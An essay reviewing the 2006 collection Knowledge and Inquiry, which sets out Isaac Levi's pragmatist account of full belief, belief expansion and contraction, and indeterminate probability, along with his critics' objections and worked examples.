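# Knowledge and Inquiry (2006): Isaac Levi and his critics on belief, probability and self-prediction

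## The book and Levi's account of certain but revisable belief

*Knowledge and Inquiry: Essays on the Pragmatism of Isaac Levi* (Cambridge University Press, 2006) is a collection in which nineteen philosophers examine Levi's views and Levi answers them at the end. Levi (1930–2018) taught at Columbia University and spent his career studying how a rational person should change her beliefs and make decisions. He worked in the pragmatist tradition of Charles Sanders Peirce, William James and John Dewey. Pragmatists in this tradition treat thinking as an activity with goals and judge methods of thinking by how well they serve those goals.

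Erik J. Olsson, a philosopher at Lund University in Sweden, edited *Knowledge and Inquiry* to mark Levi's retirement from Columbia's John Dewey professorship. In the preface, Olsson calls the book far more than a Festschrift, the customary volume of tributes to a retiring scholar, and that seems fair. The contributors wrote their essays specially for the book and had an electronic draft of Levi's then unpublished *Mild Contraction* to work from. Many of them raised objections. Levi's replies fill 54 pages, less than three for each of the twenty essays. Levi (2006), in *Replies*, warns at the outset that the shortage of room may make him blunt.

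The essays after Olsson's introduction are not grouped into parts, but neighbouring essays tend to share a theme. The first few concern Levi's debt to the older pragmatists and his view of certainty. The next essays cover indeterminate probability and rules for adding and giving up beliefs. The later ones concern rationality and the mind, and Levi's thesis that a person cannot predict her own choice while making it also comes up there. Three essays fit these themes less closely. Maurice Pagnucco compares Levi's account of abduction (the stage at which an inquirer identifies candidate answers) with accounts from artificial intelligence research. Olsson denies that "red or blue" is a potential answer to a question about a colour. Johannes Persson compares Levi's view of dispositions with that of the social theorist Jon Elster.

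### Starting from the beliefs one has

Descartes recommended doubting everything that could coherently be false and rebuilding from whatever survived. Peirce thought this kind of doubt was a pretence, because people do not become unsure of a sentence by putting a question mark after it or by noticing that it could logically be false. Real doubt needs a positive reason, usually a surprise. On Peirce's belief-doubt model, a person starts with beliefs she does not question, something unexpected unsettles them, and she inquires until she has a settled belief again.

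Levi adopts this model and concludes that a person need not justify her present beliefs to herself, but must justify changing them. The book's introduction, *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi* (Olsson 2006), borrows an example from *Mild Contraction*. Before the invasion of Iraq, George W. Bush and his associates presumably had no doubt that Saddam Hussein possessed weapons of mass destruction, and so saw no point in further inspections. On Levi's view, they did not have to justify this belief to themselves, although they arguably owed a justification to the public and to the United Nations. When they later came to believe that the weapons had not existed, they should have been able to justify that change even to themselves.

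This example is uncomfortable for Levi because the belief was false and the people who held it had, by their own standards, no reason to check it. More generally, scientists often gather evidence for theories they already accept, which is hard to explain on the belief-doubt model unless they are trying to persuade someone else.

Levi's model also conflicts with most current theories of knowledge, which he calls "pedigree epistemology". Reliabilists say that a belief counts as knowledge only if a reliable process produced it. Foundationalists want to trace a belief back to impeccable first principles. Both look at where a belief came from, while Levi, in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980), wanted epistemologists to care about improving the stock of beliefs people already have.

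### Full belief and serious possibility

In *Levi's Challenge and Peirce's Theory/Practice Distinction*, Boyd repeats an example from the same 1980 book. Someone is about to toss a coin, which may land heads or tails. It is also logically possible that the coin will fly off towards Alpha Centauri, but she rules this out entirely, rather than giving it a tiny probability, because it conflicts with what she knows about coins.

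Her *full beliefs* are the propositions she accepts as certainly true and treats as settled in inquiry and action. A *serious possibility* for her is any proposition consistent with everything she fully believes. Heads and tails are both serious possibilities, but the trip to Alpha Centauri is not. What counts as a serious possibility depends on the person and the time. For a friend who knows that the coin has two heads, tails is not a serious possibility.

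Full belief is therefore much stronger than what people usually mean by "I believe so". It consists of what a person treats as settled when she assigns probabilities to whatever remains open. Levi also insisted, in 1980, that a rational person has only one such set of settled beliefs at a time, so she may not treat a proposition as settled when betting and as open in the laboratory.

### How a certain belief can be corrigible

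Levi came to think that people could be certain about matters of fact, but he began as a fallibilist, holding that any such belief might be mistaken. According to Olsson, the difficulty was that everyone must admit that their views may change, which seems to forbid accepting any substantive empirical claim as true now. Yet people plainly do accept such claims. Levi later said that in the 1960s he had coped with the problem "by remaining in a fog of confusion". By 1971 he had concluded that admitting one's views may change has no bearing on whether one can accept something as true now.

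His solution separates two judgments. To call a belief certain is to say that, given everything the person now fully believes, there is no serious possibility that it is false. To call it *corrigible* is to say something about her future opinions, namely that new evidence may give her good reason to stop holding it. The coin tosser can be certain that the coin will come down and still allow that she might one day change her mind about how coins behave.

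In a 1998 paper, Levi answered the objection that scientists have been certain of many theories that turned out to be false, so their successors should expect the same of their own theories. He argued that this objection undermines itself because it relies on present doctrine to judge past theories false. If present doctrine is full of errors, that judgment loses its support, and nobody has explained why it alone should be exempt from doubt. Levi's argument does stop a person from using her own full beliefs as evidence that those same beliefs are false. It has less force against the more modest conclusion that people should be fully certain of fewer things to begin with.

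A harder problem remains. Suppose that an inquirer is certain of some claim. Why would she ever give it up? Levi thought that the answer depends on what she is aiming at, and that Peirce had chosen the wrong aim. Levi gave the name "messianic realism" to the view that inquirers should aim, at every stage, at the true and complete theory that lies at the end of all inquiry. The trouble comes in a few steps:

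1. The inquirer is certain that her present beliefs are true.
2. So, from where she stands, the true and complete theory must contain all of them.
3. If she gives one up, she runs a risk that she will never get it back, and may even end up accepting its denial.
4. Either outcome takes her away from her goal, so she can never justify giving up a belief. She may only add new ones.

Her beliefs would then be incorrigible, which Peirce certainly did not want. Levi accepts the first step but rejects the aim. Under what he calls "secular realism", an inquirer should try to avoid error, as she now judges it, only at the next change of belief. She need not be concerned now about whether she will fall into error five changes later.

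This allows for *contraction*, which means giving up a full belief without adding its denial. Someone who contracts adds no beliefs, so she runs no risk of error at the next step. She does lose information, but Levi lets her look as far ahead as she likes when judging that loss. She may expect that giving up part of her present theory will make room for a later one that explains more, and that prospect can justify the temporary loss. Levi (2016) writes in *How infallible but corrigible full belief is possible* that James told inquirers to seek truth and avoid error, but should have told them to seek information and avoid error.

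It is a little odd to look far ahead when seeking information but not when avoiding error, and the arrangement can seem like a device for restoring corrigibility. In *The Fixation of Belief and Its Undoing* (1991), Levi openly accepted that secular realism does away with the idea of scientific progress as progress towards the truth, though science can still progress towards theories that inquirers have more reason to value.

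### Objections from the side of Peirce and James

Levi makes much of his case by criticizing Peirce, and Cheryl Misak, a University of Toronto philosopher who has written extensively on Peirce, thinks the criticism is mistaken. Boyd sets it out as three claims that Levi finds in Peirce and that cannot all be true. The first is that every belief is open to revision. The second is that no belief about a matter of fact ever reaches maximum certainty, so every logical possibility is a serious one. The third is that what a person knows determines what is seriously possible for her. The second and third claims together imply that people can know only logic, set theory and mathematics, since knowing anything else would mean excluding a logical possibility. Levi holds that those truths are beyond revision, which contradicts the first claim.

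One possible solution is that Peirce had separate standards for science and for practical life. He wrote that action requires belief without reservation, while a scientist must be ready to dump "his whole cart-load of beliefs" when experience goes against them. In 1980 Levi read the passage this way and objected to the double standard. Olsson reports that Levi later told him he no longer found this reading plausible in context.

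Misak would rather deny that there is a conflict. In *Peirce, Levi, and the Aims of Inquiry*, Misak (1987) had already argued that Peirce and Levi agree on the fundamentals, including certainty, the revision of belief and the aims of inquiry. Her essay for the 2006 volume again presents their differences as smaller than Levi does. Boyd finds a fuller argument in her 2004 work, where she separates practical certainty from absolute certainty. People are practically certain of beliefs they do not doubt, but they lack absolute certainty because, for Peirce, a true belief is one that would survive inquiry pursued as far as it could fruitfully go, and nobody can tell when inquiry has gone that far. So a person can hold a true belief without doubting it and still be unable to know that it is true. Boyd objects that this only moves the double standard. If the bare logical possibility of error is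 not reason enough to doubt a belief, it is unclear why it should be reason enough to doubt the further belief that one knows.

In his reply, Levi agrees with Misak in admiring Peirce's account of fixing belief, on which present beliefs need no justification and rational inquirers judge all of them to be true. He says they disagree over how Peirce developed the account. He points to "The Fixation of Belief", the essay in which Peirce compared four methods of relieving doubt. There Peirce made the settlement of opinion the sole object of inquiry and expressly denied that inquirers aim to settle it with *true* belief. Levi thinks that inquirers should also care about avoiding error at the next step, though he does not ask them to aim at the final theory. Much of the time, an inquirer who followed Levi would behave the same way as one who followed Misak's Peirce, but the two would differ when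 somebody proposed that they give up a belief they were sure of.

Gava, in a 2014 review of Levi's collection *Pragmatism and Inquiry*, defends Peirce on this point. He argues that an inquirer can aim at the truth in the long run and still be ready to change her mind. While she is certain of a claim, it would be irrational to give it up. If new evidence or a contradiction makes her doubt it, she is no longer certain, and giving it up no longer looks like a step away from the truth. This argument works well when a surprise has led her into contradiction, since she then has to give up something anyway. It works less well when her beliefs are consistent and she is wondering whether to suspend one of them so that she can consider a rival theory fairly. She then needs a reason to move from certainty to doubt, and aiming only at the truth in the long run doesn't give her one. Levi's argument still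 holds in cases of this second kind, which are a narrower range than he claimed.

André Fuhrmann (2006) approaches the matter through James in *Is Pragmatist Truth Irrelevant to Inquiry?*. He reports that Levi sees pragmatism as first of all a method and only secondly, perhaps, a theory of truth. Levi drops the pragmatist theory of truth, on which truth is the ideal limit of converging inquiries, because he thinks it does not fit the role of truth in the method. Fuhrmann agrees that inquirers are guided by what they now take to be true, but he still sees a use for absolute truth. In Olsson's summary, it provides a reason for changing one's theoretical preferences. The thought seems to be that inquirers differ in temperament, with some prizing simplicity and others caution, and that they may never converge unless their temperaments do. Someone who wants to reach the truth then has a reason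 to reconsider what she values in a theory. Levi holds that an inquirer should seek belief without also requiring that the belief be permanent. This is consistent with everything else he says, but it does not explain what could lead an inquirer to revise her preferences.

Bengt Hansson, a philosopher at Lund, objects to Levi's requirement of certainty. Hansson (2006), in *Infallibility and Incorrigibility*, accepts Levi's distinction between infallibility, which is maximum certainty at a moment, and incorrigibility, which is permanent certainty. But he suggests relaxing the first, so that present beliefs need only be *sufficiently* certain and may not be robust enough to survive whatever comes. Levi resists this because he thinks belief has no point if it falls short of absolute certainty. The coin example shows why. If the tosser is only 99.99 per cent sure that the coin will come down,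 the alternative is still a serious possibility and belongs in her calculations. She would then be reasoning only from her probabilities, and "belief" would just be a name for the high ones.

A drawback of Levi's account is that full beliefs, taken literally, must be rare, since people are absolutely certain of very little. Belief that falls short of certainty is also useful, because it lets people tell each other what they believe without reciting all their probabilities, which would take far too long. Hansson's proposal fits ordinary speech better, but Levi's gives belief a definite role in reasoning. The choice between them depends on whether a theory of belief is meant to fit ordinary speech or to define that role.

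### Commitment and performance

If people are to justify their changes of belief, they must have some control over them. Many philosophers deny that they do. For W. V. Quine, coming to believe something is responding to stimulation, and nobody can be answerable for that. Levi replies by distinguishing *commitment*, what a person is bound to believe, from *performance*, what she manages to believe. She can take on a commitment much as she can make a promise, and her commitments are what she has to justify.

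Olsson illustrates the difference between commitment and performance with a geographical example. A woman believes that the French city of Nancy lies south of Hamburg and has no view about Helsinki. She then looks at a map and comes to believe that Helsinki lies north of Hamburg, which changes her commitments. Her two beliefs entail that Nancy lies south of Helsinki, so she is now committed to believing that too, even though it hasn't occurred to her. When it does, her performance improves but her commitments stay the same.

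People fall short of their commitments when they can't calculate well enough, are overwhelmed by emotion, or are distracted. Levi's theory sets these failures aside and describes changes from one ideal state, in which every commitment is met, to another. Classical thermodynamics similarly describes changes between equilibrium states. How a person gets from a muddled state to an ideal one is a separate study.

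Olsson doubts that the distinction answers Quine. He argues that a theory of commitments has no significance for actual inquiry unless committing to a belief makes a person at least somewhat likelier to hold it. But Quine and his allies would reject that link, so the reply partly assumes what it needs to prove. Olsson adds that readers who already accept the link can find the distinction very useful, and that Levi had other purposes for it. One was to stop pretending that principles of rationality serve mainly to explain and predict behaviour. That purpose is defensible, but it doesn't help with the objection, which was about whether an inquirer can use the theory.

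Sven Ove Hansson (2006), in *Levi's Ideals*, raises a related worry about Levi's formal models. To idealize can mean to simplify for clarity, as physicists do when they ignore friction, or to describe a perfection that people should strive for. People often confuse the two senses, which need different defences. Believing every consequence of one's beliefs is harmless as a simplifying assumption but more doubtful as a goal, because what suits a thinker with unlimited capacity may be poor advice for someone with limited time to decide. Levi needs both senses, since in *The Covenant of Reason* (1997) he used principles of rationality as standards to which performance should conform.

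Akeel Bilgrami, Levi's colleague at Columbia, applies Levi's idea of commitment to psychoanalysis. In *Psychoanalysis as Technology*, Bilgrami (2006) recalls that Levi would "hammer away" at him for years until he saw beliefs and other intentional states as commitments. He contrasts commitments with dispositions, which are facts about how a person tends to behave and set no standard for her. On his account, a neurosis is a failure of a person's dispositions to accord with her commitments, and psychoanalysis works to bring the two back into line.

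Levi replies that the commitments he has in mind are not moral ones. A person can have such a commitment even if she is unable to meet it, and her failure to meet it does not entail that she accepts criticism for it. This fits the geography example, since no one can draw every consequence of what she believes. But it also makes Olsson's objection harder to answer. If someone can have a commitment while being unable to fulfil it and unmoved by criticism, then taking one on guarantees very little about what she will go on to believe.

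### Other people

In *The Knowledge Business*, Philip Kitcher (2006), another Columbia colleague, largely accepts Levi's account of one person's thinking, including the point that people rely on routines for taking in new beliefs from perception and from what others tell them. But he objects that it doesn't go far enough. Most of what anyone believes comes from other people, and which sources deserve trust depends on institutions that could be better or worse designed. He argues that a pragmatist who wants to improve beliefs should want to improve those institutions as well.

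Levi addresses his theory mainly to the individual inquirer, on the ground that public systems of inquiry are bound to generate inconsistencies. An inconsistent set of full beliefs excludes every possibility, so it can't serve as anyone's standard. In 1991 he argued that when two people disagree, each can retreat to the beliefs they share, giving up no more than they need to, and inquire from there without begging the question against the other. Denying them that option would, in Peirce's phrase, block the road of inquiry.

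Common ground of this kind gives two disputants a place to start, but it doesn't help a third person decide which of them to trust. She will also want to know how each arrived at the belief. In the Iraq case, the public had good reason to ask this about people who felt no need to examine their own belief.

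## How beliefs should be added and given up

Levi treats a change of full belief as a choice, which the inquirer should make in whatever way best serves her goals. The two basic changes are *expansion*, which adds a full belief, and *contraction*, which removes one. He breaks every other change down into a series of these.

Some expansion involves no choice at the time. Someone who reads a thermometer or asks a librarian accepts the answer by following a routine she adopted earlier because she thought it reliable. In deliberate expansion, a person's evidence leaves several answers open, and she has to decide whether to settle on one now or wait.

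### The acceptance rule

Olsson (2006), in *Potential Answers*, illustrates Levi's rule with a liquid that will turn red, white or blue after a chemical reaction. The inquirer could run the experiment, but it is expensive and she would like to predict the result. She can add "red" to her full beliefs, or something weaker such as "red or white", or nothing at all. (Olsson's complaint that "red or white" is no real answer is mostly about words, since he agrees that she may accept it.)

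Two quantities matter for each option A. Its credal probability, Q(A), is the probability she uses to calculate expected value. Its *informational value* is how much it would serve the aims of her inquiry, such as explanation and simplicity. Levi sets this at 1 − M(A), where M obeys the mathematics of probability but does not depend on how likely A is. If the three colours interest her equally, each has an M of 1/3. "Red or white" then has an M of 2/3, so it has a lower informational value than either colour alone because it is less specific.

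Adding A is worth 1 − qM(A) to her if A is true and −qM(A) if A is false. Weighting these by their probabilities gives the expected value:

Q(A) × (1 − qM(A)) + (1 − Q(A)) × (−qM(A)) = Q(A) − qM(A)

She should choose the option for which this is highest. The number q, which runs from 0 to 1, is her boldness. At 0 she never goes beyond what she already believes. The upper limit ensures that she never prefers a contradiction, which scores 0, to adding nothing to her beliefs, which scores 1 − q. Tamminga (2003), in *A Critical Exposition of Isaac Levi's Epistemology*, quotes an equivalent rule from Levi's 1980 book, under which she rejects every answer for which Q is less than qM and concludes that the truth lies among the others.

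Suppose red has a probability of 0.9, white 0.09 and blue 0.01. With a boldness of 0.3, "red" scores 0.80 and "red or white" scores 0.79, so she concludes that the liquid will be red without entering the laboratory. With a boldness of 0.2, the scores are 0.83 and 0.86, so she rules out only blue and may still run the experiment.

### A fair lottery

In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, the question of which ticket will win has 1,000 answers, each with a probability of 1/1,000. The answers are equally informative, so each also has an M of 1/1,000. Accepting that the winner is among some group of *k* tickets scores (1 − q) × *k*/1,000. For any boldness q below 1, this score is highest when the group contains all 1,000 tickets, so the inquirer suspends judgment. At a boldness of exactly 1, every option ties, but the rejection version of the rule still excludes no ticket.

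Suppose the question is only whether ticket 1 will win, and she finds the two answers equally informative, so that each has an M of 1/2. "Ticket 1 will lose" scores 0.999 − q/2, and suspending judgment scores 1 − q. The first score is higher once her boldness q exceeds 0.002, so even a very cautious person should become certain that the ticket will lose. But if she gave "ticket 1 will win" an M of only 1/1,000, she would suspend judgment again, however bold she was.

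Henry Kyburg, who formulated the lottery paradox, pointed out that a rule of accepting whatever is probable enough leads to accepting "this ticket will lose" for every ticket, although one of them must win. Levi avoids the contradiction by not allowing his inquirer to pool answers to different questions. Olsson (2006), in *Levi and the Lottery*, defends this restriction because he can't see what the inquirer would gain by pooling that she couldn't get by taking the questions one at a time. Each ticket she then excludes makes the remaining ones likelier to win, so eventually she has to stop. If she accepts only what is at least 99 per cent probable, she stops with 99 tickets left.

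She has avoided contradiction, but her position is still strange. At the start, the chance that the winner was among those 99 tickets was under 10 per cent, and now she is certain of it. If she had taken the tickets in a different order, she would be certain about a different 99. Under Levi's own rule, with an M of 1/2 for each answer and a boldness of 0.3, she can go further, ruling out tickets until only six are left. She could avoid this by growing more cautious or by sticking to the question of which ticket will win, but she can obey the ban on pooling without doing either.

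Olsson's own objection is to Levi's view that knowledge is simply true full belief. On this view, if someone becomes certain that her lottery ticket will lose, and it does, she knew that it would. Olsson finds this contrary to common sense. Requiring justification as well wouldn't help, because her reasons are as good as statistical reasons get. He proposes instead that knowledge is social, in that a person knows something only if any reasonable person in her position would believe it too. The ticket buyer fails this test because people differ in how cautious they are, and lotteries exist because some people don't rule out winning.

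A social theory of knowledge deals with the word "know", but the problem seems to start earlier, with full belief. A full belief is supposed to guide action, so someone who is certain that her lottery ticket will lose should be willing to give it away, however large the prize. That is at least as hard to accept as the claim that she knows it will lose, and the social theory doesn't address it.

### What is at stake

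Mark Kaplan makes a related point in *Deciding What You Know* (2006). A tired driver says he knows the bank will be open on Saturday. His partner reminds him that if he is wrong, they will miss a mortgage payment and lose the house. He takes back his claim and says they should go now. His evidence about the bank hasn't changed, but his reply is not very surprising. Kaplan holds that a person can't regard himself as knowing something while he is unwilling to act on it, so claims to know depend partly on the stakes.

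Levi's rule weighs only probability and informational value, so it leaves out the mortgage. Levi holds that the goals of an inquiry cannot be reduced to practical ones. According to the review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kaplan objects that this view gives cognitive goals absolute priority over all others. Someone could become certain of a claim because it would explain a great deal, and then stake her house on it. Levi could answer that the driver was never certain about the bank. That is plausible in this case, but it makes full beliefs even rarer.

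The reviewer restates the complaint as a financial loss. Suppose someone gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.8, and a ticket pays one dollar if the hypothesis is true and nothing otherwise.

1. She sells the ticket for $0.80, which is a fair price by her own probabilities.
2. She considers whether to accept the hypothesis and decides that she should, because its informational value is high. (If it and its denial each have an M of 1/2, any boldness above 0.4 is enough.) Its probability for her is now 1.
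3. She buys the ticket back for $1.00, which is again a fair price by her own probabilities.

She now holds the ticket she started with and is 20 cents poorer, whether or not the hypothesis is true. She has learned nothing new about it, and her basic goals are the same. The reviewer concludes that her cognitive goals count twice, once when she settles her beliefs and again when she acts on them. Levi's general answer to arguments from losses over time depends on what a person can predict about her own choices. But the reviewer's conclusion doesn't depend only on the loss. Her confidence rose from 0.8 to 1 because the hypothesis would be valuable to believe, which looks like wishful thinking.

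The reviewer would let only evidence set the probabilities that guide action. This blocks the trades, but it also lets a person treat a hypothesis as settled in her research and as open when she bets, which is the double standard Levi set out to abolish. To keep a single standard, Levi has to accept that wanting information can properly affect how a person bets.

### Giving up a belief

Contraction carries no risk of error, so its only drawback is the loss of information. Tamminga explains that Levi recognises only two reasons for an inquirer to accept that loss. Either her beliefs have become inconsistent, or she wants to give a fair hearing to a hypothesis that they rule out. In both cases she should lose as little informational value as possible.

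A person who gives up one belief may have to give up others too, because her other beliefs may entail it. In AGM, the standard account that Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985, she considers the largest parts of her belief set that no longer entail the unwanted belief, selects the best of them, and keeps the beliefs they share. Levi's late proposal, *mild contraction*, is simpler and more drastic. It yields the same results as an operation that Rott and Pagnucco (1997) arrived at in a different way in *Severe Withdrawal (and Recovery)*. On their definition, a person who gives up A keeps only the beliefs that were harder to give up than A.

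Suppose a woman fully believes that the museum opens on Mondays (A) and that her cousin owns a bicycle (B). The two beliefs are unrelated and equally hard for her to give up, but the claim that at least one of them is true would be even harder to give up. Now suppose she gives up A.

| | AGM contraction | Mild contraction |
|---|---|---|
| She gives up A | She keeps B | She loses B and keeps only "A or B" |
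| She then restores A | She believes A and B | She believes A but not B |
| She adds the denial of A instead | She believes B and not A | She believes B and not A |

Rott and Pagnucco argue that she should give up B too. To stop believing A, she must admit the possibility that the museum is closed on Mondays and her cousin has a bicycle. But she found it just as plausible that the museum is open and her cousin has no bicycle. She would have no reason to admit the first possibility and exclude the second, so she should admit both, and then she is no longer certain of B.

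Levi reaches this result using informational value. In *Rationally Choosing Beliefs*, Arló-Costa (2006) sets out the assumption that when a person retreats to what two contracted positions have in common, the result is worth as much as the less valuable of the two. Levi's argument depends on this assumption. In the example, giving up A alone and giving up B alone leave her with equally valuable positions. Giving up both leaves her with what those positions have in common, which has the same value, so she loses no informational value by giving up B as well as A. When options tie, Levi tells her to suspend judgment between them, which here means giving up both.

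It is hard to believe that nothing of value is lost with B. Mild contraction also removes every belief that was easier to give up than A, so a person who abandons a deeply held theory may lose many minor beliefs along with it. Levi can soften this objection, because he considers contraction relative to a particular inquiry, and the inquirer takes much of what she believes for granted throughout. She might take the belief about the bicycle for granted too. But then the unrelated belief is protected by the limits of the inquiry, not by the rule for contraction.

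The last row of the table is also odd. After mild contraction, learning that the museum is closed on Mondays restores her belief about the bicycle, but learning that it is open does not, because she still believes that at least one of the two claims is true. The two methods differ only when someone gives up a belief without accepting its denial.

Levi also had a reason for rejecting AGM's guarantee that restoring a belief restores everything lost with it. In a 1998 example that Tamminga quotes, an inquirer believes that Jones was HIV positive, received a drug treatment, and later tested negative. If she gives up the belief that he was treated, she should also give up the belief that he tested negative. If she later concludes that he was treated after all, she shouldn't automatically regain her belief about the test, unless she was sure all along that the treatment always works. The example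 is a good objection to the guarantee, but it gives no reason to drop a belief about a bicycle, because the treatment and the test result are closely connected. Levi's earlier method of contraction already lacked the guarantee.

In *The value of truth and the value of information*, Hans Rott (2006) argues that Levi's model of expansion succeeds better than his model of contraction. According to the Notre Dame review, Rott's grounds are that Levi says too little about informational value to support his case for mild contraction and places too many constraints on how people may give up beliefs. Rott helped to invent severe withdrawal, which Levi supports, but considers it one sensible method among several.

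Levi's way of measuring informational value supports Rott. In expansion, Levi measures it as 1 − M, and on that measure giving up B as well as A would normally be a loss, because it leaves more possibilities open. Arló-Costa acknowledges that this measure can't justify suspending judgment between tied contractions, and that Levi replaces it with one that can. A critic may reasonably suspect that Levi chose the new measure for the result it gives. In *Contraction*, Arló-Costa and Levi (2006) offer a separate reason, that anyone giving up A should keep whatever was better entrenched than A. But AGM's defenders would be happy to keep those beliefs, and want to keep some of the others as well.

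Later writers have agreed with Rott that there are several methods. Fermé, Garapa and Nayak et al. (2024) study operations that remove more beliefs than AGM contraction but fewer than severe withdrawal. Sten Lindström and Wlodek Rabinowicz thought a reasonable method should lie in this range. Baltag et al. (2026) model severe withdrawal alongside two other kinds of contraction.

### One change after another

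Horacio Arló Costa, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, favours mild contraction. His essay for the 2006 volume is mainly about sequences of changes in belief. A rule for giving up a belief doesn't determine how firmly the person should hold her remaining beliefs afterwards, and the next change depends on that. He proposes standards for such sequences, both for people whose beliefs actually change and for nested conditionals such as "if the museum is open, then if it rains we'll go there".

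According to the Notre Dame review, Levi replied that the context of a person's beliefs changes over time and may permit radical changes, so it is hard to find interesting constraints on how actual beliefs develop. This follows from his view that informational value depends on the inquiry at hand. For example, a chemist who takes up a new problem may rightly value her old beliefs differently. The reply is weaker for nested conditionals, where someone makes two suppositions in a row without time passing or the problem changing.

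### Escaping from inconsistency

A person who follows Levi's rule for deliberate expansion never chooses a contradiction, but a routine can lead her into one. The woman who became certain that her lottery ticket would lose checks the results, as she always does, and reads that it has won. She now fully believes both that it lost and that it won. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so she can no longer use her beliefs to judge what is seriously possible. Gärdenfors called this condition "epistemic hell".

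Levi at first thought she could reason her way out. She could doubt the published results, give up her belief that the ticket would lose, or suspend judgment on both, and she should choose whichever option lost the least informational value. Olsson (2003), in *Avoiding Epistemic Hell*, objected that any reason for preferring one option would have to come from her present beliefs, which now support every conclusion equally. He suggested that Levi should deny that there is any legitimate escape and ask inquirers to consider, before they accept anything, whether it might later cause a permanent breakdown. This would give people a new reason not to become certain that a lottery ticket will lose.

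In *Contracting from epistemic hell is routine* (2003), Levi conceded that nobody can deliberate her way out of an inconsistent state. Instead, she follows a routine that she designed while her beliefs were still consistent. This answers Olsson's version of the objection, because she can follow a routine without consulting her beliefs. It is less clear that she would design a good one. While she is certain that the ticket will lose, she must regard any report that it has won as a mistake, so she has some reason to plan to ignore such reports. But under Levi's secular realism, she should not worry now about errors that she might make several steps later, so she can plan to give up whichever belief would be the smaller loss.

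In *Why Inconsistency Is Not Hell*, Otávio Bueno (2006) attributes the trouble with inconsistent beliefs to the classical logic behind most theories of belief change, in which a contradiction entails everything. He proposes a paraconsistent logic, in which it doesn't, so that people can still reason with inconsistent beliefs. He adds that a theory can be useful without being true, and that a contradiction need not damage a theory that isn't offered as true. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom, which combined classical physics with quantum rules that conflicted with it, is a familiar example.

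Levi can't accept the change of logic, because he counts classical logic among the things no inquirer should give up. He can accept much of the point about useful theories, since a physicist can work with Bohr's model without fully believing it. Levi and Bueno therefore disagree about contradictions among full beliefs. Under Bueno's logic, the woman with the ticket couldn't conclude from her contradictory beliefs that the moon is made of cheese, but she would still need to decide whether to collect the prize.

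## Whether probabilities may be indeterminate

A person's credal probabilities show which of her serious possibilities she considers more likely. Levi calls someone a "strict Bayesian" if they think an ideally rational person would assign each possibility exactly one probability. He disagrees, because a person with little evidence may decline to settle on one number, and he thinks even an ideally rational person would sometimes do the same.

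### Not knowing a chance

Suppose a woman is certain that a coin's chance of landing heads is either 0.4 or 0.6, but she doesn't know which. The chance depends on the coin and how people toss it, not on what anyone believes.

Her credal probability can still be definite. If she knows that someone drew the coin at random from a box holding equal numbers of each kind, she should give heads a probability of 0.5. Levi (1982), in *Ignorance, Probability and Rational Choice*, makes the same point about a tennis match. If all a spectator knows about the players' abilities is that a random process favouring neither player fixed them, she must still give each player an even chance of winning.

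Now suppose she has no idea where the coin came from. She may count several probabilities of heads as permissible for calculating expected value and single out none of them. Her credal probability is then *indeterminate*. This is different from being unable to say what her opinion is. Levi (1985) points out in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* that strict Bayesians readily admit nobody can identify the exact probability a person holds. Levi claims that she may have no single probability, and that she may know this.

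Some strict Bayesians would tell her to use 0.5 anyway, because she has no more reason to expect one bias than the other. This principle puts her in the same position as the woman who knows about the box, and Levi rejects it. Others would let her pick whatever number she likes. Levi (2002), in *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View*, replies that picking a definite number is then as opinionated as holding a full belief. That does no harm if she can reconsider the number, but to do so fairly she needs a position that favours neither it nor its rivals. With full beliefs, she can take such a position by suspending judgment, and Levi argues that she must be able to do the same with probabilities.

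A strict Bayesian could answer that she never needs neutral ground, because she changes her probabilities only by applying a fixed rule to new evidence. *Probability Logic and Logical Probability* (Levi 2007) objects to a similar idea in Rudolf Carnap's work because it would leave a person stuck for life with the rule she started with. I think this objection is a good reply to the Bayesian for anyone who accepts that starting points can be mistaken.

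 It doesn't settle which numbers she should allow while her judgment is suspended.

### Why Levi lets in the averages

Levi requires the permissible assignments to form a convex set, one that contains every weighted average of its members. If 0.4 and 0.6 are both permissible for heads, so is every value between them. In an early paper, *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, Kyburg and Pittarelli report that Levi requires this because any such average is a permissible way to resolve the conflict between the assignments. On this view, someone torn between two ways of weighing a risk shouldn't rule out a compromise in advance.

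Henry Kyburg agreed with Levi that probabilities can be indeterminate, but not that they must form a convex set. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he objects in *Vexed Convexity*, his essay for the 2006 volume, that when a person knows a coin's bias is either 0.4 or 0.6, convexity also admits 0.5, even though she knows that isn't the bias.

Levi had published an argument in 1984 that bears on this, which Olsson quotes in his introduction. Let *y* be her credal probability that the chance of heads is 0.4, so that 1 − *y* is her probability that it is 0.6. Her credal probability of heads is then

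0.4*y* + 0.6(1 − *y*)

If *y* is 1/2, this comes to 0.5, and if *y* is 3/4, it comes to 0.45. It equals 0.4 or 0.6 only if she gives one of the biases no weight. Levi used the argument to show that a credal probability is not a belief about a chance, since otherwise she could never suspend judgment between the two chances. It also refutes the simplest version of Kyburg's objection. A credal probability of 0.5 doesn't mean that the coin is fair, so knowing that the coin is unfair is no reason to exclude 0.5. If anything, 0.4 and 0.6 are harder to justify while she is undecided between the two biases.

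The argument does not establish convexity, however. Suppose she permits only two values of *y*, 0.3 and 0.7. Her only permissible probabilities for heads are then 0.54 and 0.46. Levi still needs his claim about compromises to show that the values in between are also permissible.

Kyburg and Pittarelli also raise a problem about repeated bets. They grant that any odds within the range may be reasonable for a single bet, but argue that in the long run only the odds that match the true bias break even. This would be a serious problem for someone who bet at 0.5 on every toss, but a woman who gives the two biases equal weight should change her odds as she sees the results. She should give two heads in a row a probability of 0.26, the average of 0.16 and 0.36, rather than 0.25. After one head, she should give another a probability of 0.52, because the first is slight evidence for the higher bias.

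Their other example is harder to answer. An agent thinks that a coin's chance of heads lies somewhere from 0.1 to 0.5, and that the tosses are independent. He averages the two extreme assignments for a pair of tosses. By that average, $13 is a fair price to pay for a ticket that returns $100 on two heads, and $25.50 is a fair price at which to sell one that returns $150 on heads followed by tails. If the true chance is *p*, his opponent's expected gain from both trades is

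−250*p*² + 150*p* − 12.5

This is zero when *p* is 0.1 or 0.5 and positive in between, reaching $10 at 0.3. Whatever the bias, the agent can't expect to gain, and he may expect to lose. The trades look fair to him only because the average gives weight only to the two extremes. Levi's theory doesn't require the trades, and a cautious person would refuse them, but it is awkward that the theory permits them at all.

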